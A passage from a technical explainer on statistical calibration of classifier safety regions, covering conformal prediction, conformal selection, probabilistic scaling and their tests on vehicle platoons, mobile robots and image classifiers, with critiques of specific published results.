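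Brom and Weigang also tried a rule that computes a bound at every threshold but searches upward from the most permissive one. It let the software decide more items than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and fewer in none. But it has no general guarantee, because each bad region tested before the first good one adds another chance of accepting a bad region by luck. In the table above, the search would start at ρ = 0.2 and accept it immediately.

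### Selecting from a batch

A factory might need to decide which of 100 untested chips to ship. It needs few defective chips among those it selects from this batch, not a region that stays valid for years. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed conformal selection for such problems. The method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selections that are wrong, to a chosen level q. If nothing is selected, the share counts as zero.

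With the score they recommend for two classes, the procedure for n calibration cases and m new ones is as follows:

1. For each new case, count the unsafe calibration cases with a higher boundary value, add 1 and divide by n + 1. This is the p-value of the new case.
2. Find the largest number s such that at least s new cases have p-values of at most qs/m.
3. Select all the cases with p-values up to that cutoff.

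The last two steps are the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once. The first step uses the same ranking as a probabilistic safety region and gives the same kind of joint bound. The probability that a new case is both unsafe and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t.

Suppose q = 0.1 and the cutoff for the 100 chips is 0.04. On average, at most 4 defective chips should fall at or below this cutoff. The procedure allows the cutoff only if at least 40 chips in total fall at or below it, so that 4 would be at most a tenth of the selection. This reasoning treats the cutoff as fixed, but the procedure sets it from the data. Jin and Candès prove that the limit still holds if the calibration cases and the new ones are independent and come from the same distribution.

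They also show why a guarantee over all cases doesn't limit the error rate among selected cases. They used conformal prediction sets, which contain the true label for a chosen share of all cases (the coverage), on a collection of molecules of which only 3% were active against an HIV target. When they selected the molecules whose set contained only "active", about 80% of the selections were wrong at 90% coverage and over 35% at 99%. Most molecules had sets containing both labels, which can't be wrong, so nearly all the errors were among the few selected molecules. Conformal selection kept the share of wrong selections almost exactly at the target.

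For safety purposes, a bound on the expected share of errors is a weak guarantee. If every chip in every batch is defective, a procedure with q = 0.1 may select nothing from nine batches in ten and a few chips from the tenth. All the shipped chips are then defective, yet the false discovery rate is 10%. The cutoff also depends on the whole batch, so the method doesn't suit a vehicle that must decide about one braking event immediately.

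Two extensions allow more complicated requirements. *Multivariate Conformal Selection* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) selects cases for which several measured outcomes must lie in a target region together. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) handles either-or conditions and intervals, such as a voltage that must be neither too low nor too high.

Combining two ordinary selections, one for each end of an interval, doesn't reliably control the error rate. Suppose the first selects 100 chips as having a voltage that is not too low, and 10 of them are in fact too low. The second removes chips whose voltage appears too high, so it may keep all 10 of those and remove 40 of the other 90. The share of wrong chips then rises from 10% to 17%. Hao and colleagues instead test the whole interval with one score. In a simulation with a target error rate of 30%, 28.7%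 of their method's selections were wrong, compared with 37.7% for one of the simpler combinations.

### Certifying boxes against a written property

All these methods need labelled cases, which may be expensive. If a formula can determine whether an output is acceptable, a computer can generate and label as many cases as needed. ε-ProVe, the algorithm in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024), works this way. The user supplies a network and a property, such as that a robot's controller never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead.

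The algorithm starts with a box that contains all the inputs and draws random points from it. It labels the box safe if the network satisfies the property at every sampled point, and unsafe if the network violates it at every one. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half and samples new points from each half. It stops when the boxes reach a minimum size, which is the ε in the algorithm's name.

The guarantee uses a result Samuel Wilks published in 1942. If n random points from the box all satisfy the property, then with confidence 1 - Rⁿ, at least a share R of the box satisfies it. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound for zero unsafe cases, so 299 points would again certify 99% of the box at 95% confidence. The experiments used 3,500 points per box, which is enough to certify 99.5% of every box, for up to 10,000 boxes, with an overall confidence of 99.9%.

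For a small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe found safe boxes covering 78.5% of the input space in 0.4 seconds. An exact method took almost four hours and found 79.1%. On a version of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system often used as a benchmark, ε-ProVe covered 97.5% of the inputs in 27 seconds, and an estimated 99.3% were safe.

These shares measure volume, not how often inputs occur. Up to 0.5% of a certified box may violate the property, and if most of the inputs that occur in the box fall in that part, most decisions in the box will be wrong. Like other verification methods, ε-ProVe can't establish whether the property prevents collisions.

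### A limit that holds at every input

The ε-safe decision region defined earlier limits the chance of an unsafe outcome to ε at every input inside it. In the demonstration with two round Gaussian clouds, the densities are known and the classes are equally common. With a limit of 1%, bounding the joint error rate keeps 78% of safe cases, bounding the in-region error rate keeps 63%, and applying the limit at every input keeps only 42%. The average error rate inside this last region is 0.28%.

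Carlevaro and colleagues use Bayes' rule to prove their formula for this region. The odds that an input x is safe equal f(x | safe) p divided by f(x | unsafe) (1 - p), where p is the share of safe cases. They then require these odds to be at least (1 - ε)/ε and take logarithms to get the formula.

If two Gaussian classes have the same covariance, the boundary between them is a straight line, or a hyperplane in higher dimensions. If one class's covariance is instead a constant multiple of the other's, the boundary is an ellipsoid. Other combinations produce more general curves, such as the hyperbola in the paper's example.

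The paper states the theorem for exponential families, but the proof works for any density that is positive everywhere. Any such density can be written in the form the theorem assumes, exp(-g(x)) divided by a constant. The paper excludes the Cauchy distribution, for instance, but its density has this form with g(x) = ln(1 + x²).

When the densities are unknown, Carlevaro and colleagues' multi-cost support vector machine approximates the region from data. An ordinary support vector machine learns a different boundary direction when the share of safe cases changes, even though the region's true shape stays the same. The multi-cost version trains several machines at once. Each has its own offset and its own weight τ on errors in unsafe cases, but all share one direction. In a test with 10,000 cases, the researchers trained it once on data with 5% safe cases and once with 95%. With ten weights,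 the two directions nearly coincided.

A second step chooses the final offset by minimising a weighted error, with ε in place of τ, on calibration data that has the intended share of safe cases. As printed, the formula limits false alarms. Limiting missed hazards requires 1 - ε instead, as the paper points out. In a Gaussian example with ε = 0.05, the exact region had a miss rate of 0.9%, and approximations with linear, quadratic and cubic boundaries had miss rates of 0%, 0.2% and 0.9%.

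The agreement is encouraging, but a low miss rate can't prove that every input meets the limit. The second step also doesn't provide a failure probability δ. An engineer who wants a proven bound can take the learned shape and certify the error rate inside it by counting errors on fresh cases.

### Why no method can certify every input without assumptions

Suppose a method guaranteed, for any data source, that with confidence 1 - δ no input in its region had a chance above ε of being unsafe. The guarantee would have to hold for a source with no hazards and with continuous inputs, so that the same input practically never occurs twice. It would also have to hold for a second source that is identical except in one tiny pocket of inputs, where every case is unsafe.

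If the pocket has a probability of one in a hundred million, the chance that 10,000 calibration cases include one from it is at most one in 10,000. If they include none, the two sources produce the same data, and the method returns the same region for both. For the guarantee to hold for the second source, the method must leave out the pocket with probability at least 1 - δ. It must therefore leave out the pocket almost as often for the first source, where the pocket is harmless.

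The pocket could be anywhere, so the argument applies to every part of the input space. Considering ever smaller pockets shows that the region can contain at most a fraction δ of all cases on average, even when no case is unsafe. If δ is one in a million, such a region is useless. A method that ignores the data and returns the whole input space with probability δ, and an empty region otherwise, does equally well.

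If the engineer knows the form of the densities, or that the chance of a hazard changes slowly from one input to the next, cases outside the pocket provide information about it. Without such assumptions, more calibration data doesn't help, because the data can always miss a smaller pocket.

Without such assumptions, error rates can still be guaranteed for groups of inputs that occur often enough to be counted. Ten yes/no conditions, such as night, rain and heavy load, combine to form 1,024 groups. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% in all of them together at 95% confidence takes at least 988 cases labelled safe in each group, none of them actually unsafe, or about a million cases in total. Certifying only the twenty single conditions, such as "rain" and "no rain", takes 597 such cases in each. If every condition splits the cases evenly, roughly 1,200 cases are enough, because each case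 counts in ten groups.

A bound on the error rate for a broad group, such as rainy cases, gives only a weaker bound for a combination of groups, such as rainy nights. If the in-region error rate in rain is at most 1% and half of the rainy cases occur at night, the rate on rainy nights is at most 2%. But if only one rainy case in fifty occurs at night, the bound is 50%, so the operator must collect separate cases for rainy nights.

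## Calibrating with conformal prediction instead

Conformal prediction can also be used to bound the joint error rate. It gives each input a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. Vladimir Vovk and others developed it starting in the late 1990s, separately from the control-engineering work behind probabilistic scaling, the calibration procedure described so far. Carlevaro and colleagues applied it to scalable classifiers in 2024.

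### From scores to sets of labels

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, takes a trained model and a separate calibration set. The procedure in Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, comes down to four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the label y fits the input x badly.
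2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases with its true label.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold s_ε is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 - ε), rounded up.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score is at most s_ε.

The set then contains the true label with probability at least 1 - ε. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and ε = 0.05, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If the new case comes from the same source, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, which puts it at or below the threshold.

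This argument needs only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Independent cases from one source satisfy it. The score can be any function of the input and label, but a poor score produces sets too large to be useful. With fewer than 1/ε - 1 calibration cases (19 for ε = 0.05), the required rank exceeds n and every set must contain all the labels.

### A score from the boundary value

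A scalable classifier already supplies a suitable score. Carlevaro and colleagues define it as

s(x, y) = -y ρ̄(x),

so the label "safe" (+1) has the score -ρ̄(x) and the label "unsafe" (-1) has the score ρ̄(x). An input deep inside the safe side has a high boundary value, which makes "unsafe" a bad fit. With a threshold of 0.4, three braking events would get the following sets:

| Boundary value | Score of "safe" | Score of "unsafe" | Set of labels |
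|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | -0.8 | 0.8 | {safe} |
| 0.3 | -0.3 | 0.3 | {safe, unsafe} |
| -0.6 | 0.6 | -0.6 | {unsafe} |

The conformal safety region consists of all inputs whose prediction set is exactly {safe}. Here, those inputs have a boundary value above 0.4, so the region is the same as the classifier's region at ρ = 0.4. For neural networks, Carlevaro and colleagues show that this score is the usual one (one minus the estimated probability of the label) shifted by a half. A constant shift doesn't change the ranking, so both scores give the same sets.

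An unsafe case inside the region is missing its true label, which gives the joint bound in one line. If C(x) is the set of labels for x and S the region, then

Pr{y = -1 and x ∈ S} ≤ Pr{y ∉ C(x)} ≤ ε.

The first inequality is somewhat loose because the middle term also counts safe cases whose set lacks "safe", and these use up part of the allowed error. In the demonstration with two round Gaussian clouds, the classes mirror each other, so each accounts for half of the sets that lack the true label. With ε = 0.01 and plenty of calibration data, the joint error rate is therefore 0.5%, and the region keeps 69% of safe cases instead of the 78% possible at a joint rate of 1%.

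An engineer who cares only about missed hazards can recover the difference by giving "safe" the lowest possible score for every input. Then only unsafe cases can have their true label left out of the prediction set. The boundary becomes the r-th highest boundary value among the unsafe calibration cases, where r is ε(n + 1) rounded down. If there are fewer than r unsafe cases, the region is the whole input space, as in probabilistic scaling.

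### A reversed inequality and an unnecessary absolute value

Carlevaro and colleagues set ρ to |s_ε|, the threshold without its sign, and compare the resulting region with the conformal safety region. The two can differ only at inputs whose boundary value is exactly |s_ε|. Their Proposition 2 states that such a difference implies a positive s_ε, but their own definitions imply a negative one. An input in the conformal region but not in the other must satisfy

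-ρ̄(x) = s_ε and ρ̄(x) > s_ε.

Substituting the first condition into the second gives -s_ε > s_ε, so s_ε is negative. The printed proof has ρ̄(x) < s_ε in the second condition, which reverses the result. Their Theorem 3 should therefore state that the regions coincide when s_ε ≥ 0, not when s_ε ≤ 0. The version Carlevaro and colleagues published in the journal Machine Learning in July 2024 contains the same error.

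The error bound still holds, because the region at |s_ε| always lies inside the conformal region. With continuous scores, inputs almost never fall exactly on the disputed boundary, but a small decision tree gives many inputs the same score, so a whole group could lie on it. A sign error in one of the paper's examples could do more harm to someone who copies it. The threshold is 2.8113, but the text gives ρ as -2.8113, which would enlarge the region instead of shrinking it.

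The absolute value itself has a larger practical effect. When the trained classifier errs on more than a share ε of cases, s_ε is positive and uncertain inputs get both labels. When it errs on fewer, s_ε is negative and inputs near the original boundary get an empty set. The region at |s_ε| leaves these inputs out, so it starts to shrink again as the engineer allows more errors. The table shows this for the two Gaussian clouds, with the best straight-line classifier, an error rate of 7.9% before calibration, and boundary values measured as distances:

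| ε | Threshold s_ε | Safe cases kept at ρ = \|s_ε\| | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 69% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.23 | 88% | 2.5% |
| 7.9% | 0 | 92% | 3.9% |
| 20% | -0.57 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 50% | -1.41 | 50% | 0.1% |

A smaller ε gives a smaller region, as Carlevaro and colleagues write, but only while ε is below the classifier's error rate. Setting ρ = s_ε, keeping its sign, avoids this problem. The joint bound still holds, because the prediction set for any unsafe case with a boundary value above s_ε excludes the true label. With ε = 20%, this region contains 98% of safe cases and has a joint error rate of 10%.

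### An average over calibration sets, or confidence in one

Conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 - ε. That probability is averaged over both the new case and all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With the calibration set actually collected, the share of new cases whose prediction set misses the true label may be higher than ε.

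Without ties, this share follows a Beta distribution with parameters l and n + 1 - l, where l is ε(n + 1) rounded down. With 999 calibration cases and ε = 0.05, the parameters are 50 and 950. The average share is then exactly 5%, but about 48% of calibration sets give a share above 5%. The middle 95% of all sets give shares between 3.7% and 6.4%. With the minimum of 19 cases, the average is still 5%, but more than one calibration set in eight gives a share above 10%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes.

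A factory that recalibrates its chip inspection every morning can reasonably use the average, since good and bad calibration sets balance out over the year. A manufacturer that sets one boundary for a vehicle model and keeps it for ten years draws only one calibration set. If that set is unlucky, every vehicle has the same excess risk while the boundary is in use. Probabilistic scaling suits the manufacturer better, because its bound holds for the one calibration set with confidence 1 - δ.

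Conformal prediction can give this kind of guarantee too. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that it takes only a stricter threshold. Suppose the engineer runs the procedure at a level ε′ below ε, and let r be ε′(n + 1) rounded down. Then the share of missing labels is at most ε with confidence 1 - δ if

B(r - 1; n, ε) ≤ δ.

This is the binomial condition that the order-statistics theorem imposes in probabilistic scaling. For 999 calibration cases and ε = 5%, it gives the following levels:

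| Guarantee | r | Level ε′ |
|---|---|---|
| Average over calibration sets | 50 | 5% |
| 95% confidence | 39 | 3.9% |
| δ = one in a million | 21 | 2.1% |

Vovk also gives a simpler but much cruder rule, which subtracts √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) from ε. For 95% confidence, it sets ε′ at 1.1%. For a δ of one in a million, the result is negative, so 999 cases would not be enough.

Conversely, probabilistic scaling with 2,064 cases and r = 52 picks the same boundary as the version of conformal prediction that counts only missed hazards, at a level of 52/2,065, or 2.5%. The two calibrations therefore differ in which rank they use and in whether errors on safe cases count toward the allowed error rate. Carlevaro and colleagues draw a sharper contrast, writing that conformal prediction provides "only a qualitative measure of model uncertainty" while scaling corrects the classifier. This is hard to reconcile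 with their own conformal safety regions, which they build by moving the same boundary. Toscano-Duran and colleagues tried both calibrations on their simulated robots.

The guarantee that holds only on average is weaker, so it needs fewer cases. At ε = 0.05, it needs 19, whereas a guarantee with a δ of one in a million needs 270.

### When one class carries most of the errors

Both guarantees apply to the error rate over all cases, so they can hold even when one class has a much higher error rate than the other. Vovk measured the difference on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 messages labelled as email or spam. He trained a model on 2,602 messages, calibrated it on 999 with a 5% error target and tested it on the other 1,000, repeating this with eight random splits. On average, the prediction sets lacked the true label for 5.75% of all messages, close to the target, but the error rate was 3.64%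 for email and 9.06% for spam.

Calibrating each class separately fixes this. To decide whether a label belongs in the set, the engineer compares its score with a threshold based only on calibration cases that truly have that label. On Spambase, this changed the average error rates to 5.10% for email and 5.15% for spam. The two classes can also have different target error rates. Vovk suggests a strict target for email, since losing a real message does more harm than letting some spam through.

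Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon (2025), in *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation*, point out that if coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label, is at least 1 - ε in every class, it is also at least 1 - ε overall, but not the reverse. Overall coverage is an average of the class figures, weighted by how common each class is. Guaranteeing coverage in every class requires at least 1/ε - 1 calibration cases from each class. Vovk advises having at least about 100 in each category.

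For a safety region, the threshold for "unsafe" is the one that matters. Suppose 103 of 2,064 braking events end in a collision, and ε = 0.05. The version that counts missed hazards as a share of all cases has r = 103, so it puts the boundary at the lowest boundary value of any collision and leaves the other 102 collisions inside. Calibrating on the collisions alone gives r = 5, which leaves four inside and bounds the miss rate at 5% on average over calibration sets. For 95% confidence that the bound holds for the particular boundary, r drops to 2 and only one collision may remain inside.

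This threshold uses the same ranking as the umbrella algorithm for Neyman-Pearson classification. Vovk described the threshold four years before that algorithm, for spam filters with email as the protected class, and noted that the stricter version with a δ also applies to it.

### Three classifiers and hidden network traffic

Carlevaro and colleagues tested their conformal safety regions on the data about tunnels disguised as internet address look-ups. Each of the 10,000 examples has 12 features, which are the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the query size, the answer size and the time between them. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis how heavy its tails are. They calibrated a support vector machine, an SVDD sphere and a logistic regression at values of ε from 0.05 to 0.5.

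For all three classifiers, the overall share of prediction sets that omitted the true label stayed within ε and rose roughly in line with it. The safety region's joint error rate rose more slowly than ε, as expected when some of the errors that ε limits occur on the other class. At small ε many examples got both labels, and at large ε more got an empty set.

The errors by class, which the paper gives in plots and words, were less even:

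| Classifier | Errors by class |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Both classes close to the overall rate |
| Support vector machine | Always lower for tunnels than for harmless traffic |
| SVDD | Lower for harmless traffic than for tunnels, with a gap that widens as ε grows |

All three versions met the same overall guarantee, but the SVDD version's errors fall mainly on tunnels, so it is a poor choice for an administrator who wants to catch intruders. The support vector machine has a low error on tunnels, which means that it misses few of them and makes more of its errors on harmless traffic. Carlevaro and colleagues instead interpret this pattern as a tendency to keep false positives low. Calibrating each class separately would have removed most of this unevenness, but the experiment didn't include it.

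They also write that the results far surpass those of their 2021 trial-and-error method on the same data. The new method has a proven bound, but the smallest ε they tried was 5%. The older procedures had already reached observed error shares of about 1%, so the experiment doesn't show that the new regions contain fewer errors.

### A thousand classes and a change of pictures

The gap between overall and class-by-class coverage can be much wider when there are many classes. Sharma and Dutta (2026) examined three families of vision-language models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* In the title, "marginal coverage" means overall coverage, and "zero-shot" means the models classify images without further training on the candidate classes. They do this by comparing each image with written descriptions of those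 classes.

Sharma and Dutta set the thresholds on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, aiming for 90% coverage. They then tested the models on sketches of the same classes. The theorem requires calibration and test cases to come from the same source, so it no longer guaranteed that coverage. Overall coverage still dropped only to about 86% in all three families.

Some classes had far lower coverage. With 50 sketches per class and a true coverage of 90%, practically no class should fall below 70% by chance. Between 10% and 12% of classes did, and in the worst class no set contained the true label. The overall figure stayed high because the sets contained the true label 97% to 99% of the time when a model's first choice was correct, compared with 65% to 75% when it was wrong. Classes that the models seldom recognised in sketches therefore had low coverage.

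Results on photographs barely predicted which classes would fail on sketches. A class's coverage on sketches correlated strongly with the model's accuracy on sketches of that class (0.68 to 0.72), but only weakly with accuracy, confidence or coverage on photographs of it (0.06 to 0.19). Larger models were more accurate, but the share of classes with coverage below 70% stayed between 10% and 13%.

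Sharma and Dutta then compared several repairs. The table shows the results for CLIP on sketches:

| Calibration | Data from sketches | Overall coverage | Coverage of worst class | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One threshold per class | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| One threshold per group of similar classes | None | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
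| Conf-OT, which realigns the scores using the new images | Unlabelled images | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| One threshold per class | Labelled images | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Class-by-class calibration on photographs raised the coverage of the worst class on other photographs from about 20% to between 52% and 55%. The improvement didn't carry over to sketches, because the thresholds that the classes needed there were almost unrelated to the ones set on photographs. Raising the overall target to 99.9% instead brought CLIP's worst class to only 31%, with an average of 453 labels in each set.

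Fillioux et al. (2026) had earlier reported more favourable results in *Are Foundation Models for Computer Vision Good Conformal Predictors?* They found that APS, a popular score that adds up the model's estimated probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one, kept its overall coverage across several difficult settings. Sharma and Dutta also used APS for their main results, but its overall coverage fell as low as 65% for OpenCLIP on a collection of deliberately difficult photographs. In medical imaging, Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *LATA*, also report uneven coverage between classes, especially when labelled examples are few and some classes are rare.

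Labelling enough new images is expensive with so many classes. A 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases per class, so with five or fewer sketches per class, the prediction sets had to include every label. Even 15 sketches per class, or 15,000 in total, raised the coverage of the worst class to only about 53%. A classifier that distinguishes only safe from unsafe needs far fewer labels.

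## What the trials found in vehicle platoons, mobile robots and image classifiers

Researchers have tested calibrated safety regions on simulated vehicle platoons, simulated small mobile robots and standard collections of real images. Two related trials tested danger-warning systems on recorded driving and real quadcopter flights. Most of the results agree with the proven bounds, but the printed error rates are easy to misread. The platoon table in particular seems to list a different rate from the one the theorem limits.

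### Simulated braking in platoons

Carlevaro and colleagues trained on 3,000 of their 20,000 simulated braking events and calibrated on 10,320 for ε = 0.01, 2,064 for ε = 0.05 and 1,032 for ε = 0.1, with r = 52 each time. If they tested on all the remaining events, the test sets had 6,680, 14,936 and 15,968. The paper instead gives the test size as the training size minus the calibration size, which is negative for ε = 0.01.

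They compared a support vector machine, an SVDD sphere and a logistic regression, all with Gaussian kernels. Each had nine settings, combining three values of τ, the weight on errors in unsafe cases, with three values of η, which controls how closely the classifier fits the training data. For every setting they printed an error rate from the test set and the number of safe calibration events inside the region. The table shows the lowest and highest values across the nine settings:

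| Classifier | ε | Safe events in region | As share of all calibration events | Printed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.01 | 825 to 2,361 | 8% to 23% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| | 0.05 | 486 to 844 | 24% to 41% | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| | 0.1 | 357 to 495 | 35% to 48% | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| SVDD | 0.01 | 2,395 to 3,548 | 23% to 34% | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| | 0.05 | 678 to 889 | 33% to 43% | 0.05 to 0.06 |
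| | 0.1 | 463 to 529 | 45% to 51% | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| Logistic regression | 0.01 | 5,350 to 5,378 | 52% | 0.02 |
| | 0.05 | 889 to 953 | 43% to 46% | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| | 0.1 | 558 to 597 | 54% to 58% | 0.06 to 0.10 |

The choice of settings matters most when ε is small. At ε = 0.01, the best support vector machine keeps almost three times as many safe events as the worst, with the same guarantee. At ε = 0.1, the difference is less than 40%.

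The paper doesn't give the number of safe events in each calibration set, so the false alarm rate has to be estimated. One logistic regression region at ε = 0.1 contains 597 safe events out of 1,032, so at least about 58% of all events must be safe. At ε = 0.01, the best support vector machine therefore leaves at least about 60% of safe braking events outside its region, where they would trigger false alarms. The best SVDD sphere leaves out at least about 40%. At ε = 0.05, these minimums fall to about 30% and 25%.

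Carlevaro and colleagues describe the balance between the guarantee and the size of the region as good. That may be true for a designer choosing speeds and gaps in advance, who only needs a region large enough to work in. But a driver who is warned during half of all harmless braking events would probably soon ignore the warnings. Carlevaro and colleagues also write that the regions are larger than those from the 2021 trial-and-error method on the same data, but they give no figures for the older method.

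### Which error rate the platoon table contains

Carlevaro and colleagues label the printed error as the joint error rate, the share of all events that are both collisions and inside the region. If that were right, 28 of the 81 entries would exceed ε, although under the theorem each region has at most a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it.

The entries are also too high for the procedure that produced them. With r = 52, the average joint error rate should be about half of ε, which is 0.5%, 2.5% and 5% for the three values of ε. For ε = 0.01, that means about 34 missed collisions among 6,680 test events. An entry of 0.04 would mean about 267, far too many to be explained by chance.

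The in-region error rate, the share of events inside the region that end in a collision, is a better explanation. Calibration leaves 51 collisions inside the region whatever the classifier and settings, unless scores are tied. The joint error rate and the miss rate should therefore each be nearly the same across all nine settings at a given ε. The in-region rate should fall as the region includes more safe events, because the same 51 collisions make up a smaller share of the events in it.

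The SVDD entries follow this pattern closely. At ε = 0.05, the three smallest regions contain 678, 678 and 763 safe events and have a reported error of 0.06. The other six contain 876 to 889 safe events and have a reported error of 0.05. Dividing 51 by the total number of calibration events in each region gives predicted errors of 7.0%, 7.0% and 6.3% for the three smallest regions and about 5.5% for the others.

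A comparison of all the entries with the values expected for each rate gives the following average gaps, in percentage points:

| Rate | SVDD entries | All 81 entries |
|---|---|---|
| In-region error rate | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Miss rate | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Joint error rate | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The miss-rate row is based on the assumption that 42% of events are collisions, the highest share possible with 597 safe events. A lower share would make the fit worse.

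The in-region reading is inferred from the printed numbers; Carlevaro and colleagues do not state it. It matches their description of the experiment, which refers to the probability of a collision inside the region. It also explains how the difference could have gone unnoticed. Many of the regions contain about half of all events, so a joint error rate of ε/2 becomes an in-region rate close to ε, as a reader would expect.

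Converting the entries back shows whether the theorem's bound held. Take the highest entry, 0.16 for a support vector machine at ε = 0.1. The region contains 357 of the 1,032 calibration events as safe events, or 34.6%. If these make up 84% of the region, the region contains 41.2% of all events, and the joint error rate is 0.16 × 41.2%, or 6.6%. The same calculation for every entry gives these joint rates:

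| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected average | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Support vector machine | 0.1% to 0.3% | 1.5% to 2.3% | 3.9% to 6.8% |
| SVDD | 0.3% to 0.5% | 2.1% to 2.4% | 4.9% to 5.5% |
| Logistic regression | 1.1% | 0% to 1.4% | 3.5% to 6.2% |

Every rate is within its bound except the one for logistic regression at ε = 0.01, and the SVDD rates are close to the expected averages. The 1.1% could be anywhere between 0.8% and 1.3%, because the paper rounds its entries to two decimals.

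A second problem with logistic regression is that its region shrinks as ε increases, when it should grow. The share of calibration events that are safe and inside the region drops from 52% at ε = 0.01 to between 43% and 46% at ε = 0.05, which is too large a drop for sampling error to explain. Tied scores might explain why the error at ε = 0.05 is so low, since a tie at the boundary can leave fewer than 51 collisions inside, but they can't explain why the region at ε = 0.01 is so large. Until someone repeats the experiment, the SVDD results are the best evidence from this trial.

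The support vector machine with the smallest region at ε = 0.01 has an in-region error rate of 4%, four times ε, because its region contains so few safe events. One therefore can't infer from the SVDD entries that the method keeps this rate near ε.

### Robots that cross each other's paths

Narteni and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of five minutes each in a program called Navground. In each one, 20 wheeled robots, each 8 centimetres in size, travelled back and forth between targets 4 metres apart, half of them along one arm of a cross and half along the other. All the robots in a run shared three randomly chosen settings:

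- the safety margin σ, the distance a robot tries to keep from others, between 0 and 10 centimetres
- the time η within which it must be able to stop, between 0 and 1 second
- the relaxation time τ, which is longer when a robot changes its velocity more slowly, also between 0 and 1 second

A run counted as unsafe if it included at least one collision. A case is therefore a whole run, and the safety region is a set of robot settings. With ε = 0.1, the certificate means that at most 10% of randomly chosen settings both lie in the region and lead to a collision during the run. But an operator picks one combination of settings and keeps it, and the chance of a collision with that combination may be well above or below the average.

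The classifier was a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel. For calibration, Narteni and colleagues used 5,000 runs with r = 250 and δ = one in a million. Their paper gives the miss rates and the shares of safe runs kept. The other two rates in the table follow from these if 47% of runs include a collision:

| Region | Miss rate | Safe runs kept | Joint error rate | In-region error rate |
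|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 18% | 89% | 8.5% | 15% |
| Probabilistic scaling | 7% | 84% | 3.3% | 7% |
| Conformal prediction | 10% | 85% | 4.7% | 9% |
| Two readable rules | 21% | 70% | 9.9% | 21% |

The 47% comes from how the settings were sampled. A margin above 7 centimetres covers 30% of the sampled range and includes a reported 49% of the safe runs and 8.6% of the unsafe ones. If p is the share of runs that are safe, then 0.49p + 0.086(1 - p) = 0.30, so p is about 53%, which leaves about 47% unsafe. The same calculation for the other rules puts p between 52% and 54%.

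The uncalibrated classifier already had a joint error rate below 10%, so this trial was not a demanding test of the method. Calibration lowered the miss rate from 18% to 7% or 10%, while the share of safe runs kept fell by only four or five percentage points. That is a small loss for the improvement compared with the platoon results at ε = 0.01. The looser ε is probably one reason. Another is that three settings determine much of the outcome.

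The region could have been larger under the same certificate. For ε = 0.1, the sample-size rule requires only 1,032 runs. With 5,000 runs, the exact binomial condition allows r to be about 400, which would raise the average joint error rate from 5% to about 8% and keep more of the safe runs in the region.

The reported miss rate of 7% is lower than expected for r = 250. The calibration set should contain about 2,350 runs with a collision, so leaving 249 of them inside the region gives a miss rate of 10.6%. The conformal result is closer to that figure. The difference between 7% and 10.6% is on the safe side, but chance could explain it only if the test set was small.

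### Turning the region into readable rules

The boundary of the calibrated region is a curved surface in three dimensions, which is hard to hand to a technician. Narteni and colleagues therefore extracted simple rules with a method called Anchors. It starts from one input and looks for short conditions under which the classifier almost always gives the same label. Applied to inputs close to the boundary, it produced the same four rules for both kinds of calibration:

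| Rule for "no collision" | Safe runs kept | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| τ at most 0.51 seconds | 67% | 34% |
| σ above 5 centimetres | 76% | 19% |
| τ at most 0.25 seconds | 36% | 13% |
| σ above 7 centimetres | 49% | 8.6% |

Narteni and colleagues combined the last two rules, so that a setting counts as safe if σ is above 7 centimetres or τ is at most 0.25 seconds. The combined rule wrongly counts 21% of the runs with a collision as safe, three times as many as the region from probabilistic scaling, and it also includes fewer of the runs without a collision. The researchers call this a promising compromise between safety and transparency.

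The certificate doesn't cover the rules, because calibration set the support vector machine's boundary and not the thresholds in the rules. The rules' joint error rate of 9.9% is just within the 10% limit, but the procedure didn't guarantee that.

An engineer who wants a readable rule with a guarantee can calibrate the condition "σ above ρ" directly, because it is a scalable classifier whose boundary value is σ itself. With r = 250, calibration should put the threshold between 5 and 7 centimetres. A technician could apply this rule with a ruler, but it would keep between 49% and 76% of the safe runs, fewer than the support vector machine keeps.

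There is also a margin that rules out collisions altogether in this simulator, as long as the robots sense each other perfectly. Narteni and colleagues give it as

σ = 2v(Δt + τ + τ_rot),

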